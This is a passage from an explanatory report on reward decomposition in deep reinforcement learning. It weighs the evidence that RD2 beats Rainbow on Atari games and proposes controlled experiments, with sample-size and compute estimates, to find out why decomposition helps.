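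Three runs are enough to see a difference as large as the one between DQN and Rainbow, because even poor runs of Rainbow beat good runs of DQN. The RD2 reviewers saw large margins over Rainbow, and Lin and colleagues report a lead on every game they show, so luck alone probably doesn't explain the whole result. Game selection and tuning are more serious concerns, because more runs on the same games would not address them.

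No independent group appears to have repeated either Atari comparison. Lu and colleagues built on RD2's losses in 2024, but they studied explanations rather than how quickly agents learn.

### A baseline from 2018

Rainbow was a strong baseline among agents of its kind, but it is no longer close to the best Atari agents. DI-engine's *R2D2*, a guide to one of Rainbow's successors, reports that the newer agent significantly improved on the previous state of the art on the standard set of 57 games. The two agents are not directly comparable, because R2D2 adds memory to the network and collects experience from many copies of the game at once.

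The main question about decomposition is whether it would still help a stronger agent. If components mainly give the network better features, an agent that already learns good features another way may gain little from them, but if they reduce the number of inputs each prediction needs, a stronger agent could still benefit. The published comparisons with Rainbow cannot distinguish these cases.

### The missing controls

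To identify the cause, researchers would have to keep the networks, losses and settings the same and change only the component rewards. The three main explanations predict different results:

| Component rewards | If real components matter | If any different predictions help | If network size matters |
|---|---|---|---|
| Equal halves | No gain | No gain | Gain |
| Arbitrary split | Little gain | Gain | Gain |
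| True sources | Large gain | Gain | Gain |

The components of an arbitrary split should add up exactly to the original reward. For example, component 1 could receive a share w of each reward and component 2 the remaining 1 − w, where w comes from a fixed network with random weights. A second version could split the reward by screen position, which would help explain the result on *StarGunner*. If discovering components is worth the effort, the discovered components should do better than both of these splits.

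If different predictions do help, two more versions of the agent could show how. One would keep the component targets but have all the Q-networks share the same features. The other would give each network its own features but train only the total. A third version could predict something unrelated to reward, such as the next screen, to test whether predicting components helps more than a different auxiliary task.

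RD2 can estimate component rewards for any state and action, which also allows a cleaner test that isn't possible with the 2019 method. Researchers could train RD2 once, freeze its reward networks and give them to a new agent. If the components themselves help, this agent should learn faster from the beginning, without RD2's slow start. Researchers should then compare it with another new agent that receives frozen components from an arbitrary split of the reward.

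Detecting a 5-point difference with 80% probability would take about 12 runs of each version on a typical game, assuming the variation that Tanaka and Mahmood found for Rainbow. Testing seven versions on six games would therefore take about 500 runs. Full-length training for that many runs would take roughly 2,000 GPU-days on 2021 hardware, based on Agarwal and colleagues' estimate.

Starting with Monster-Treasure would take much less computing time. The true components are known, and runs are short enough that researchers could repeat every version hundreds of times. Lin and colleagues used the game to check RD2's components and masks, but they did not report whether an agent with those components learned to reach the treasure sooner.
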